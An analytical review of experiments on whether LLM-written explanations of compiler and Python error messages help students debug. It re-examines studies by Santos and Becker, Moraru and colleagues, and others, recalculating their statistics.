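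In *On Novices' Interaction with Compiler Error Messages* (2017), Prather, Pettit and colleagues redesigned Athene's error messages and used several measures to test them on one class. One measure was a set of six short quizzes, each with a faulty piece of code and its error message. Students had to state where the error was, what it was and how to fix it. Each student saw a handwritten message in three quizzes and only the standard message in the other three. Among the 27 students who took all six, 17.3% of answers were wrong with standard messages and 6.2% with handwritten ones, a significant difference.

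The benefit did not appear when students had to write a program. All 31 students had 35 minutes to solve a problem while describing their thoughts aloud to an observer. Those who finished took an average of 15 minutes 46 seconds, within the range of 13 to 18 minutes for three earlier classes with standard messages. The average score was 67%, well below the earlier classes' 84% to 90%, but those classes, unlike this one, could look at their old programs. Six of the ten students who failed got stuck on the basic structure of a program, for which Athene had no handwritten messages. Without those six, the average score rises to 84.8%, but removing failures after seeing the results is risky for the same reason as averaging only successful times.

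The observers' notes were more encouraging. Students opened a handwritten message 32 times, and in 22 cases their next change fixed the error or moved towards a fix. Prather and colleagues also noticed that students who struggled but eventually finished had raised the average time, even though the messages had helped them most. They saw this pattern, which is the same as in the invented trial, only because observers watched the students work.

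Even when every submission is logged automatically, the result can depend on which outcome is measured. Zhou and colleagues compared LLM explanations with standard messages on eight outcomes. The difference was significant for wheel spinning (p = 0.032) and for the score of the last submission (p = 0.041), but not for the number of submissions (p = 0.363). If the explanations had no effect, eight independent tests at the 0.05 level would still have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one significant result. Researchers can guard against this by naming their main outcome before the trial starts.

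### One person's rating and one person's result

When one group in a trial gives higher ratings on average but debugs no better on average, individual learners' ratings may still be related to their own debugging results.

Ratings can be a poor guide to which message helps learners more, even when a teacher could use them to find the stuck students in one class. Suppose that ten learners get a standard error message and another ten get an LLM explanation. In each group, six fix the program and four fail. Those who get the standard message rate it 3 out of 5 if they succeed and 2 if they fail. Those who get the LLM explanation rate it 5 if they succeed and 4 if they fail. The average rating is 2.6 for the standard message and 4.6 for the LLM explanation, but the fix rate is 60% for both. Within each group, however, every learner who succeeds gives a higher rating than every learner who fails.

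To test whether learners who rate an explanation more highly also debug better, researchers have to compare ratings with results among people who saw the same kind of message, and control for skill and program difficulty. Moraru and colleagues collected the necessary data, since each participant gave one set of ratings and made one repair. They report a correlation of 0.37 between success and skills test scores, but don't report how success was related to ratings. Pettit and colleagues compared survey totals with submission totals, and Zhou and colleagues collected no ratings. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret if participants gave their ratings after the repair, because success could have caused the high ratings. Collecting ratings both before and after the repair would help show whether it had.

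Of these trials, Prather and colleagues' comes nearest to such a comparison, because they watched each student work and then asked whether the messages had helped. The students who did not finish disagreed on this, and too few of them had seen a handwritten message to show any pattern. One of them received the same message ten times in a row and ignored it the first nine times. He then read it and corrected the error, but still ran out of time. He called the messages helpful, which is consistent with his correcting that error but not with his failing to finish the task.

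## A timed test with six C programs: compiler, expert and GPT-4 messages

An LLM explanation usually contains a repair, which a standard error message lacks, and a longer, friendlier description of the problem. A trial that compares only these two messages cannot show which difference matters. In *Not the Silver Bullet*, Santos and Becker added a third message, written by a human expert, which proposed the same repair as the language model's. If students worked faster with the expert's message than with the model's, the reason must be how the messages presented that repair.

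### One class and six broken programs

The 106 participants were first-year students from one class at University College Dublin, who took part during their lab sessions. Each student had to fix six C programs, each with a different error. One program used "#const" instead of "#define", and another used a keyword (a word with a reserved meaning in C) as a name. The other four errors were a missing parameter (an input to a function), a missing curly brace, an attempt to change the value of a constant, and an assignment written backwards.

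Each student worked on two programs with the standard message from the C compiler GCC, two with a handwritten message, and two with an explanation by GPT-4. The order rotated among the students, so each program appeared with all three kinds of message, and 27 to 44 students saw each combination of program and message. Some programs took longer to fix than others regardless of the message, so Santos and Becker compared the messages separately for each program.

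Timing started when the code editor loaded. Students edited and ran the program until they thought they had fixed it, then submitted it. They could skip a program after five minutes, and the platform would have stopped them after ten, though nobody took that long. Teaching assistants made sure that students did not use ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, but students could still search the web for an error message and read sites such as Stack Overflow. The control condition was therefore a GCC message plus the internet, which is how most people debugged before language models. This is more realistic than a GCC message alone, but it also made it harder for the other messages to outperform GCC's, because students who were baffled by a message could look for an explanation online.

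### Three messages for "#const"

GCC's one-line error message, "invalid preprocessing directive", is accurate. But to fix the error, a student has to know that a directive is an instruction beginning with "#" that the compiler carries out before translating the rest of the program. The student also has to remember or look up that the correct directive is "#define".

The handwritten message quotes the faulty line and proposes "#define" in place of "#const".

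GPT-4's much longer message begins by repeating GCC's line word for word. A student reading from the top first sees the same jargon as in the control condition, then background on directives, two possible repairs, and finally the corrected program.

According to Santos and Becker, GPT-4 and the expert suggested equivalent fixes for all six programs. A grader checking only for a correct fix would have given both full marks. But the messages differed in several ways at once, including their length, the position of the answer and the amount of code they printed. The experiment can therefore show that presentation matters, but not which part of it matters. One obvious candidate is the time needed to read a longer message.

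### The repair times

For each program, Santos and Becker first tested whether time-to-fix differed among the three kinds of message. They found no significant difference for the backwards assignment (p = 0.147) and did no further tests on it. For the other five programs, they compared the messages in pairs using Tukey's test, which corrects for the higher chance of a false positive when making three comparisons. The differences below are between median times.

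| Error in the program | GPT-4 against GCC | Handwritten against GCC | Handwritten against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "#const" instead of "#define" | 4.9 s faster (p = 0.893) | 44.0 s faster (p = 0.003) | 39.0 s faster (p = 0.002) |
| Keyword used as a name | 28.6 s faster (p = 0.006) | 63.4 s faster (p < 0.001) | 34.8 s faster (p < 0.001) |
| Missing parameter | 15.1 s slower (p = 0.021) | 0.5 s faster (p = 0.716) | 15.6 s faster (p = 0.157) |
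| Missing curly brace | 50.6 s faster (p = 0.373) | 122.3 s faster (p < 0.001) | 71.6 s faster (p < 0.001) |
| Changing a constant | 6.3 s faster (p = 0.996) | 53.0 s faster (p = 0.031) | 51.6 s faster (p = 0.029) |

Participants debugged the program that used a keyword as a name faster with GPT-4's messages than with GCC's, but they were slower with GPT-4's on the program with a missing parameter. Their times did not differ significantly on the other three. With the handwritten messages, they were faster than with GCC's on four of the five programs, by between 44 seconds and two minutes.

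The missing parameter is the exception. The expert's message saved students only half a second over GCC's, so GCC's must have been about as usable as a good human one. When the standard message already works, an explanation adds nothing and can only slow students down, as GPT-4's apparently did.

Even GPT-4's one win, a saving of 28.6 seconds, excludes the 16 to 30 seconds it took to write a full response. Counting that time would have erased most or all of the saving.

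The three results without a significant difference are only weak evidence that GPT-4's messages didn't help. With the missing brace, the median time for GPT-4 was 51 seconds shorter than for GCC. That was a bigger saving than on the program where GPT-4 was significantly faster, but the times varied too much to rule out chance. I made a rough calculation, assuming that the times varied as widely as those Moraru and colleagues recorded for standard messages. With 35 students per group, the typical time in one group would have to be about a third shorter than in the other for the difference to be significant. The experiment would probably have missed a useful saving of 15% or 20%, even if GPT-4 had given one on every program.

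The handwritten messages' advantage was large enough to show up even in this crude test, which makes it the study's firmest result. Tukey's test corrects for the three comparisons within each program but not for the use of six programs. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by six corrects for that too, and lowers the threshold to about 0.008. Three of the handwritten messages' wins over GPT-4 and three of their wins over GCC still meet it. So does GPT-4's win over GCC on the keyword program, but its loss on the missing parameter does not and may be due to chance.

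### Four programs or five

The paper concludes that handwritten messages were more effective than GPT-4's in five of the six tasks, but the published p-values support only four. The fifth must be the missing-parameter program, where the median time with handwritten messages was 15.6 seconds shorter but the p-value was 0.157. The paper's account of its results also treats that program as the exception, so four is the better figure to cite.

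In the same row, GPT-4's median was 15.1 seconds longer than GCC's, a significant difference, and 15.6 seconds longer than the handwritten message's, which was not significant. This is possible because the test compares average logarithms of the times, while the table gives medians. Two groups can have almost the same median but different numbers of very quick or very slow students.

The figures for the program that changes a constant are also slightly inconsistent. The paper reports that the median time with GCC's message was 53.0 seconds longer than with the handwritten one and 6.3 seconds longer than with GPT-4's. The median with GPT-4's message should therefore be 46.7 seconds longer than with the handwritten one, but the paper gives 51.6. At least one of the three differences is wrong, by about five seconds if only one is, but this doesn't affect any conclusion.

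A bigger problem is the headline figure, that GPT-4 outperformed the compiler in only one of six tasks. The figure is correct as a count of significant results, but it groups a 51-second saving that fell short of significance with a 15-second loss. Readers may take it to mean that GPT-4 made no difference in the other five tasks, and the paper's title, which calls LLM explanations "ineffective in practice", encourages that reading. The paper won a best paper award at UKICER, a British and Irish conference on computing education, according to SIGCSE's *Join us on to discuss why LLM-enhanced Programming Error Messages are Ineffective* (2024), an invitation to a journal club for computing teachers. The invitation repeats the figure, as most short accounts of the study are likely to.

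### What the students thought of the messages

After each program, students rated their agreement with four statements about the message and then judged its length. The shares below combine "agree" and "strongly agree" responses.

| Statement | GCC | GPT-4 | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 45% | 65% | 88% |
| Helped me understand what was wrong | 53% | 75% | 91% |
| Helped me fix the code | 53% | 73% | 92% |
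| Useful for fixing the problem | 56% | 73% | 89% |

Santos and Becker converted the answers to a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and averaged them for each student and each kind of message. Compared with GCC's messages, GPT-4's explanations scored 0.69 points higher and the handwritten ones 1.27 points higher (both p < 0.001). The share of each answer implies an average of roughly 0.3 for GCC's messages, so students were mildly positive about them. This may be because they rated the messages after the repair, and 98% of attempts had succeeded.

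Students rated the handwritten messages highest and were also fastest with them, but the ratings are misleading about the size of GPT-4's advantage over GCC. In the ratings, GPT-4 closed a little over half the gap between GCC and the expert (0.69 out of 1.27). In median time, it closed 11% of the gap for "#const", 12% for the changed constant, 41% for the missing brace and 45% for the keyword. For the missing parameter, students were slower with GPT-4 than with GCC. A department that could not afford handwritten messages and chose GPT-4 based on the ratings would expect more than half of the benefit and would probably get less.

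The contrast between clear ratings and unclear times comes partly from the analysis. Every student saw all three kinds of message, so the researchers could have compared each student's speed under one kind with the same student's speed under the others. Instead, they compared times one program at a time. Each student saw only one message per program, so those tests compare different people, in groups of about 35. The analysis of the ratings pools all six programs and all 106 students, which made it more likely to find a significant difference. A single model of all the repair times that allowed for each student's general speed and each program's difficulty would make the comparison fairer. It might well find a modest gain for GPT-4, whose median time was shorter in four of the five programs.

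Students rated the length of the handwritten messages "just right" in 88% of answers. They mostly found GCC's messages right or too short. Ratings of GPT-4's messages ranged from "way too short" to "way too long", with most near the middle. This surprised Santos and Becker, who had expected complaints that GPT-4 wrote too much. Students may not mind a long message that has just helped them fix an error. Either way, asking them about length would not have alerted a toolmaker to the problem.

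### The programs that students gave up on

Students skipped 13 of the 636 attempts, ten with GCC's messages, three with GPT-4's and none with the handwritten ones. Santos and Becker found no significant difference between the three using a chi-squared test, which compares the counts with those expected if the message made no difference.

The published counts give a different answer. Each kind of message had 212 attempts, so with no effect one would expect 13 ÷ 3, or about 4.3, skips for each. The test adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count, for the skipped and the completed attempts alike:

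(10 − 4.33)²/4.33 + (3 − 4.33)²/4.33 + (0 − 4.33)²/4.33 ≈ 12.15

The completed attempts add 0.25, for a total of about 12.4. With two degrees of freedom, that gives a p-value of about 0.002, far below the usual threshold of 0.05.

This recalculation has two weaknesses. The chi-squared test is an approximation that textbooks advise against when expected counts fall below five, as they do here. An exact test avoids this problem and gives a p-value of about 0.0015. More seriously, both tests treat the 636 attempts as independent, but each student made six of them, so a few discouraged students could account for many of the skips. Each student had only two programs with GCC's messages, so the ten skips on those programs came from at least five students. A test that compared GCC's messages with the handwritten ones by counting students instead of attempts would give a p-value of 0.002 if ten students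 skipped once each, and 0.06 if five students skipped twice each. The evidence that handwritten messages kept students from giving up is therefore good but not conclusive.

The case is weaker for GPT-4. Comparing ten skips with three, out of 212 attempts each, gives a p-value of 0.049 with the plain chi-squared test and about 0.09 with an exact test. That is borderline even before allowing for students who skipped twice.

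Still, the skips point in the same direction as the ratings, and they also affect the repair times. Each skip means a student spent at least five minutes on a program without fixing it, and time-to-fix excludes these cases. Most were in the GCC group, so its medians look a little better than they should. The effect is small if the skips were spread evenly over the six programs, but if most fell on one hard program, it could be large enough to hide a real advantage for GPT-4 there.

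### How far the results reach

The same person created the faulty programs and wrote the handwritten messages, as Santos and Becker acknowledge, so he knew exactly what was wrong in each program. Experts who write messages for a real compiler have to word them for a type of error before any student has made it. This difference may be why handwritten messages did so much better here than in most of the earlier course trials. The times recorded with the handwritten messages are best read as a measure of what a well-presented explanation can achieve, and a teacher could not get them by installing a tool.

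The control messages may also have been weaker than what students normally see. By default, GCC prints the faulty source line under its message, with a caret at the relevant spot, according to GCC's *3.7 Options to Control Diagnostic Messages Formatting*. The GCC message in the "#const" example has neither, while the handwritten one quotes the line. Some of the expert's lead over the compiler could come from that quotation alone. GPT-4's results are also less impressive if the compiler messages were weaker than usual, because it clearly beat them only once.

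GPT-4's messages were also at a disadvantage because they began by repeating the GCC line. Santos and Becker suggest that some students may have read that line and stopped there, which would explain why the times for GPT-4 and GCC were almost identical on two of the programs. Some students must have read further, since they rated GPT-4's messages well above GCC's. But if many did stop there, the experiment partly tested whether students read to the end, and a tool that put the fix first might have done better.

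The errors were not the students' own either. People debugging someone else's program have to work out what it is for before they can judge advice about it, while people debugging their own know what they intended but may overlook the mistake. It is hard to guess in which case a long explanation would help more. Because it covered one class, one language and one editor, the study also provides little evidence about older students or about Python, whose error messages differ from C's.

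The explanations all came from one prompt and one model, a June 2023 version of GPT-4. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as that version's shutdown date and recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as a substitute, so an experiment after that date would have to reuse the old explanations or test a different model. GPT-4's repairs were already correct for all six programs, so greater accuracy would not necessarily help. A newer model would have to present the repairs better, which depends partly on its prompt. *Debugging Without Error Messages* (Salmon, Hammer and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same research group, found that models reprinted the student's whole program unless the prompt told them not to, and that further training on sample explanations made the messages shorter. Nobody has yet timed students on the six programs from the Dublin test with explanations of that kind.

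## A test of two rewriting styles for Python errors

GPT-4's explanations in the Dublin test were long and opened with compiler jargon. Moraru and colleagues tested much shorter explanations of Python errors, written by a far smaller model. They also compared two styles, because a beginner and an experienced programmer may need different help with the same error. Participants again rated the explanations above the standard messages. More of them also fixed the program when given the explanations, but the experiment was too small to show whether the explanations were the reason.

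### A short style and a supportive one

The researchers designed the "pragmatic" style for experienced programmers. The prompt asked for one paragraph of at most about 25 words that named the cause and hinted at a fix without giving the corrected code. Their example for a program that tries to add text to a number is "Convert x to int before addition".

The "contingent" style was designed for less skilled programmers. Its prompt called for three to five supportive sentences. These had to begin with the error type and line number, then confirm the programmer's likely intention, for instance with a question starting "Did you mean to". They could also mention whether the error was common. For the same mistake, a contingent message would include a question about whether the reader is adding text to a number, followed by a suggestion to convert one of them.

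The two designs are based on the expertise reversal effect, a finding from educational psychology. Kalyuga, in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, explains that strong guidance can reduce the load on a beginner's working memory but may be less useful to people who know the subject, or even hold them back. A 2025 meta-analysis of the effect covered 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*. The effect suggests that the contingent style of error message should work better for novices and the pragmatic style for experts.

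Both kinds of explanation came from Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model small enough to run on a single ordinary server. Ecosyste.ms' *EXCEED Project Validation* (2025) lists it with three other small models used in the project's validation step. The researchers gave the model the program with numbered lines and the standard message. They set its temperature to 0, so it should have produced nearly the same text each time. With four programs and two styles, the experiment therefore tested about eight explanations, and one bad explanation could spoil a quarter of the results for its style.

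Llama also had no special training for this task. Vassar and Renzella (2025) trained small models on 40,000 explanations of C compiler errors, and argue that such specialised models suit teaching better than the largest general ones. A similarly specialised model might have written better explanations than Llama did.

### The skill test

Programmers are not very good at judging their own ability, so Moraru and colleagues drafted 56 multiple-choice questions to test it. The questions covered reading code, understanding error messages, and finding and fixing faults. In a pilot, 60 people answered 16 questions each. They got 10.8 right on average but thought they had got 12.2.

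The researchers kept eight questions, most of which separated high scorers from low scorers well. One question is what Python's "unexpected indent" message means. The answer is that a line has more space in front of it than it should.

Participants in the main experiment counted as experts if they answered at least six of the eight questions correctly, and as novices if they answered three or fewer correctly. Those with four or five correct answers counted as experts if they had at least five years of Python experience.

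This is a low threshold for an expert, since the pilot results imply that an average pilot participant would get about 6.3 of the eight questions right. The novices weren't complete beginners. Everyone in the main experiment had used Python before, and the researchers acknowledge that some novices may have been intermediate programmers. "Higher-skill" and "lower-skill" are more accurate names for the two groups.

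### One program and one message each

An OpenAI model generated eight candidate programs of up to 60 lines, each with a single error. The researchers checked them by hand, asked 20 people to rate their difficulty, and chose four.

Program A, which keeps a log of books, is missing a quotation mark. Program B uses the name "maximum" instead of "max" for a Python function. Program C has two decorators, which are labels that change how a function behaves, on one line instead of two. Python reads the second "@" as a multiplication sign and reports "unsupported operand type(s)". Program D uses square brackets instead of parentheses with a method, and Python reports that the object "is not subscriptable".

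The 103 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Software assigned each person one program and one kind of message, keeping the groups balanced by skill and program. The standard message went to 35 people, a pragmatic explanation to 35 and a contingent one to 33. Each person had three attempts to fix the program so that it passed hidden tests.

Participants worked at home, so the researchers blocked copying and pasting and logged when people left the browser window. Someone could still have typed the error into a chatbot on a phone. That would have most helped the people who saw the standard message, making the differences between the three messages' effects look smaller.

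The researchers also excluded people who made little effort, including some who kept submitting the same code unchanged. A participant who was stuck might do the same. If the standard message left more people stuck, these exclusions would have made that message look better than it was.

### The ratings

After the repair task, participants saw their message again and rated it on eight items. The p-values below are for the full sample and are adjusted for the three comparisons between messages on each item. A dash means the researchers reported no notable difference.

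| Item | Pragmatic against standard | Contingent against standard |
|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.095 |
| Jargon | – | – |
| Clear sentence structure | 0.022 | – |
| Simple vocabulary | 0.006 | – |
| Hard to understand (intrinsic load) | 0.002 | 0.043 |
| Wasted mental effort (extraneous load) | 0.006 | – |
| Helped recognise the concept (germane load) | 0.001 | 0.049 |
| Respectful tone | 0.0001 | 0.003 |

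All the significant differences favour the explanations, and the pragmatic style did better than the contingent one. But correcting for the eight items lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.00625. At that threshold, participants still found pragmatic messages easier to understand, better at conveying the concept and more respectful. The p-values for vocabulary and wasted effort are slightly too high (0.0063 and 0.0064). For the contingent style, only the advantage in tone remains significant.

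Higher-skill participants rated contingent messages as wordier than standard ones (p = 0.035). On average, they also rated pragmatic messages as wordier than standard ones, which surprised the researchers because the pragmatic messages were shorter. The pragmatic message may not have been shorter for program A, however. Its standard message is only about a dozen words long, so a pragmatic message of 20 to 25 words would be longer.

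According to the abstract of the 2025 master's thesis by Moraru and colleagues, which first reported the experiment, both novices and experts rated pragmatic messages "significantly more readable and helpful". But the main survey had no question about whether the message was helpful. The closest item was about recognising the concept behind the error, and the difference on that item was significant for higher-skill participants (p = 0.004) but not for lower-skill ones. Only the pilot for choosing the programs included a question about usefulness, and people in the pilot rated standard messages.

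The claim about readability is also too strong for the separate groups. Neither group showed a significant difference between pragmatic and standard messages on any of the four readability items. Vocabulary came closest, with p-values of 0.087 and 0.088. Only tone improved significantly in both groups. The full sample supports the claim that participants found pragmatic messages more readable, but there is little evidence that the least skilled participants found them more helpful.

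### Repairs by style and skill

Moraru and colleagues reported fix rates as percentages, and the group sizes show how many people each percentage is based on. Times are averages in seconds for those who succeeded, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Outcome | Standard | Pragmatic | Contingent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, lower-skill | 6 of 13 (46%) | 7 of 13 (54%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Fixed, higher-skill | 15 of 22 (68%) | 18 of 22 (82%) | 19 of 21 (90%) |
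| Fixed, everyone | 21 of 35 (60%) | 25 of 35 (71%) | 24 of 33 (73%) |
| Time, lower-skill | 472 (375) | 254 (179) | 396 (437) |
| Time, higher-skill | 393 (390) | 352 (378) | 431 (528) |
| Time, everyone | 416 (378) | 325 (333) | 424 (501) |

Contrary to the prediction, the contingent style, which the researchers designed for novices, had the lowest fix rate among lower-skill participants and the highest among higher-skill ones. The researchers suggest that the longer text may have overwhelmed weaker programmers. That is plausible, but the pattern depends on very few people. If two more lower-skill participants had succeeded with contingent messages, that style would have had the highest fix rate in both groups.

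The result is not good evidence against the expertise reversal effect either. That effect is mainly about how well people learn from different kinds of instruction, but this experiment measured only one repair per person, with no later test. A lower-skill participant who failed with a contingent message might still have learned more from it than someone who succeeded with a pragmatic one.

In the thesis's discussion, the researchers write that contingent messages significantly improved fix rates for experts, even compared with pragmatic ones, but their numbers contradict this. Experts succeeded in 19 of 21 cases with contingent messages and 15 of 22 with standard messages, a difference with a p-value of about 0.13 in an exact test. They made only one more repair with contingent messages than with pragmatic ones. In the abstract and conclusion, the researchers correctly state that the improvements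 in debugging were not significant.

The times are even less certain than the fix rates. People who succeeded with pragmatic messages took 91 seconds less on average than those who succeeded with standard ones, but the times varied so widely that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from five minutes faster to two minutes slower. The largest gap, 218 seconds among lower-skill participants, comes from comparing seven people with six. The average time with contingent messages was eight seconds longer than with standard ones.

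### How large a benefit the experiment could miss

The experiment found no significant gain in debugging, which could mean that the explanations do not help or that the experiment had too few participants to detect a benefit. A confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, can show how large a benefit the experiment might have missed.

Combining the two styles gives the most precise comparison. With an LLM explanation, 49 of 68 participants fixed the program, or 72.1%, compared with 60.0% for the standard message. The difference is 12.1 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one such experiment to the next, is

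√(0.600 × 0.400 / 35 + 0.721 × 0.279 / 68) ≈ 0.099

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 19 points, either way, so it runs from roughly −7 to +31. An effect of −7 would mean that the explanations caused one person in 14 to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, while +31 would mean that they helped nearly one person in three succeed who would otherwise have failed. Because the interval includes both, a teacher couldn't use this result to decide whether to adopt the tool or ban it.

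The experiment is even less informative about lower-skill participants, who are closest to the learners most of these tools serve. Their fix rate was 48% with an explanation and 46% with the standard message. The interval for the difference runs from about −32 to +35 points, so the experiment can't rule out a large effect in either direction. For higher-skill participants, the difference was 18 points, with an interval from −4 to +40.

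The same figures show how many people a better experiment would need. Suppose that the explanations really do raise the fix rate from 60% to 72%, and that researchers want an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The usual formula for the size of each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 0.12² ≈ 240

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 significance threshold, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Two groups of 240 would have nearly five times as many participants as this experiment did. A gain of 12 percentage points would be worthwhile, since it means one extra repair for about every eight people.

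The experiment found higher ratings but did not establish whether debugging improved. The difference in ratings was statistically significant with the same 103 people partly because a five-point scale records more detail than a yes or no. To show that ratings improved but repairs did not, researchers would need a confidence interval for the effect on repairs narrow enough to rule out a useful benefit.

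### When the standard message points to the wrong line

The overall fix rates also hide large differences between the four programs.

| Program | Standard | Pragmatic | Contingent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: missing quotation mark | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 8 |
| B: "maximum" for "max" | 6 of 8 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| C: two decorators on one line | 5 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| D: wrong brackets | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 8 |

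Program A resembles the two-line program with the missing bracket. Some Python strings begin and end with three quotation marks, but the string on line 17 ends with only two. Python therefore keeps reading until the next set of three, which should have started another string but ends this one instead. From there on, Python treats opening marks as closing marks and vice versa. The last set, on line 36, opens a string that never closes. Python reports an "unterminated triple-quoted string literal" there, although line 36 is correct and the mistake is 19 lines earlier.

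Participants with the standard message knew what kind of mistake to look for but had to search the file for it. The prompts told Llama to work out the line number from the code rather than copy it from the error message. According to Moraru and colleagues, both of Llama's explanations of program A named the correct line and cause. Eleven of the 17 participants with an explanation fixed the program, compared with three of the nine without one.

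An explanation should help most with program A, because the standard message gives the wrong line and the explanation corrects it. For the other three programs, the standard message already gives the right line, so an explanation can mostly just make the problem clearer. Without program A, the fix rate is 75% with an explanation and 69% with the standard message, and the gap shrinks from 12 points to about 5.

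The evidence for this is suggestive at best. An exact test on program A alone gives a p-value of about 0.22. All three lower-skill participants who got the pragmatic explanation of program A failed, although the explanation named the correct line. More people succeeded on program D with the standard message, possibly because the explanation hindered the others, but a difference of two or three people could easily be due to chance.

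### Choosing an explanation during the repair

Moraru and colleagues conclude that sorting people into novices and experts beforehand is too crude. They want future tools to choose the style, detail and tone of an explanation based on the programmer's behavior during the repair, such as how long they take, how much code they change, how many runs fail and whether the same error keeps returning.

Their data give some support to the first half of this argument. Skill test scores had a correlation of 0.37 with success, so they account for only about 14% of the variation in who fixed the program. A weak programmer may have recently made an error that a strong one has never met.

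Most participants who failed the first time never succeeded, although they had two more tries with the same message. Someone who fails with a 25-word hint probably needs a different explanation, and a tool could easily detect the failure. The tool could start with the pragmatic style and give more detail only when a repair fails, which would spare everyone else the extra reading.

But the experiment did not test an adaptive tool, so the benefit remains a guess. Such a tool can also misinterpret a programmer's behavior. A long pause may mean that the programmer is confused, or that they are thinking productively and would rather not be interrupted.

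A simpler approach would adapt to the error rather than the person. A tool could compare the line in the standard message with the line the model identifies as faulty, and show an explanation prominently only when they differ. The results for program A make this worth trying, though it would work only if the model located faults more reliably than the interpreter.

Moraru and colleagues propose a follow-up trial of one to three weeks in an introductory programming course. It would compare the standard, pragmatic and contingent messages on students' own assignments, and add exam results and delayed tests to see whether any gains last.

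## Trials in running programming courses

Both timed tests gave participants someone else's program with a single planted error. In a running course, students debug their own programs for weeks, and the homework system can log every attempt. Researchers can study hundreds or thousands of people this way, and can switch the explanations off to see what students have learned. But they have less control, because students can skip tasks, ask a friend or open ChatGPT in another window.

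### Fewer attempts in a large online course

The best evidence that LLM explanations help with debugging comes from a randomised controlled trial in a free online introduction to programming. In *A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1*, Wang, Mitchell and Piech (2024) randomly assigned learners to receive standard error messages, messages improved by one of several existing methods, or messages improved by one of two new methods. One new method used OpenAI's GPT to write an explanation on the spot, and the other drew on the course's discussion forum.

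*A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1* reports that students given GPT's explanations repeated an error in their next attempt 23.1% less often than students given standard messages, and resolved an error in 34.8% fewer additional attempts. These figures come from the abstract on Stanford's website, and the version in the conference programme gives 23.5% and 36.1%. GPT's explanations were the most helpful of the types tested, and their effect did not differ significantly between students from different social and demographic backgrounds.

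Both percentages are relative, so their practical value depends on how often students repeat errors to begin with. In Pettit and colleagues' C++ course, the repeat rate was 13.7% with standard messages. A 23.1% reduction would lower it to 10.5%, or about three fewer repeats per hundred errors. The fall in attempts would be easier to notice, since a student who usually needs three more tries after an error would need about two.

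According to the abstract, the course had 8,762 students from 146 countries, but many of them probably contributed little data. *The GPT Surprise*, by Nie, Chandak and colleagues, describes a course with the same two figures, and Piech worked on both studies, so it is probably the same course. Only 5,831 of its students were still active after the first week. Even if those students were divided among several kinds of message, each group would be far larger than the groups of about 35 in the timed tests.

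Few students in the control group are likely to have had LLM explanations from elsewhere. Nie and colleagues report that in a survey after the course, about 2% of students said they had used ChatGPT outside the class. If the trial were repeated today, most students in the control group could paste an error into a chatbot, so the measured gain might well be smaller, even if the explanations were better.

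A second classroom test had a similar result. Lee, Liu and Cai used GPT-4 to explain six common categories of Python error to students in an introductory course on natural language processing. *Code Debugging with LLM-Generated Explanations of Programming Error Messages* (2024) reports that the explanations raised the share of successful corrections. The prompt contained no worked examples, so a teacher could easily write a similar one.

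### More submissions in a small course

In *Enhancing Programming Error Messages in Real Time with Generative AI* (2024), Kimmel, Gipson and colleagues added GPT-4's feedback to Athene, the homework tool from Pettit and colleagues' study, and submissions rose. They prompted GPT-4 not to give code or straightforward instructions, and tried the feedback on one extra-credit assignment, a program that lists the prime factors of a number. Students got a hint after every submission, whether the program failed to compile, crashed or printed the wrong answer.

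The 42 students who attempted the assignment averaged 6.4 submissions each, significantly more than in any of the previous ten years. Kimmel and colleagues had predicted fewer submissions.

Of the 33 students who answered a survey, 23 wanted the feedback on other assignments, but only 7 thought that this assignment had taken them less time than usual, so at least 16 wanted the feedback again without believing that it had saved them time. On average, students slightly disagreed that the feedback had made the assignment easier to complete (2.87 on a scale from 1 to 5). Fourteen thought they had learned more than usual, 16 saw no difference and 3 thought they had learned less.

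The rise in submissions doesn't show that the hints made debugging harder, because submitting had also become a way to ask for help. Before the change, a student who submitted a faulty program got back a compiler message or a failed test. Afterwards, the student also got a new hint. One student described submitting repeatedly to find out what was still missing. Pettit and colleagues had seen the same behaviour years earlier with Athene's handwritten messages.

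The comparison with earlier years has other weaknesses. Athene records only what students submit, and the course encourages them to compile on their own computers first. Students in 2023 could also use ChatGPT directly, which most of the earlier classes could not. Kimmel and colleagues did not measure what students learned. Their result is mainly a reason to be careful about counting submissions when each one brings a reward. Students in Wang and colleagues' course probably had the same incentive to submit more often, but it would have raised the number of attempts, so it cannot explain the fall in that study.

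### Hints and test cases in a Python course

Heickal and Lan (2026), in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, compared two kinds of AI feedback in an autumn 2025 trial, analysing 6,693 submissions from 215 students in a Python course. After a failed submission, students got no AI feedback, a short hint in plain language, or a test case, which is an example input with its correct output, chosen here to expose the fault in the student's program. The small model gpt-4o-mini wrote both kinds of feedback from the problem description and the student's code, so many of its hints concerned wrong answers rather than error messages.

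Students with hints were more likely to eventually solve the problem. The odds of success, meaning the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, were 2.33 times as high as without AI feedback (p = 0.004). Heickal and Lan write that students with hints were "more than twice as likely" to succeed, but that confuses odds with probabilities. If 80% of students succeeded without a hint, the odds would be 4 to 1. Multiplying them by 2.33 gives 9.3 to 1, or a success rate of 90%, which would still be a worthwhile gain.

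Effects on other measures were much smaller. At any given attempt, the success rate was 9% higher for students with hints (95% interval 1% to 19%). The next submission after a hint passed more tests 34.5% of the time, compared with 31.4% without AI feedback, and the three conditions did not differ significantly (p = 0.50). Oddly, hints barely changed the next attempt but more than doubled the odds of eventual success. The benefit may have built up over several hints, or the groups may not have been comparable.

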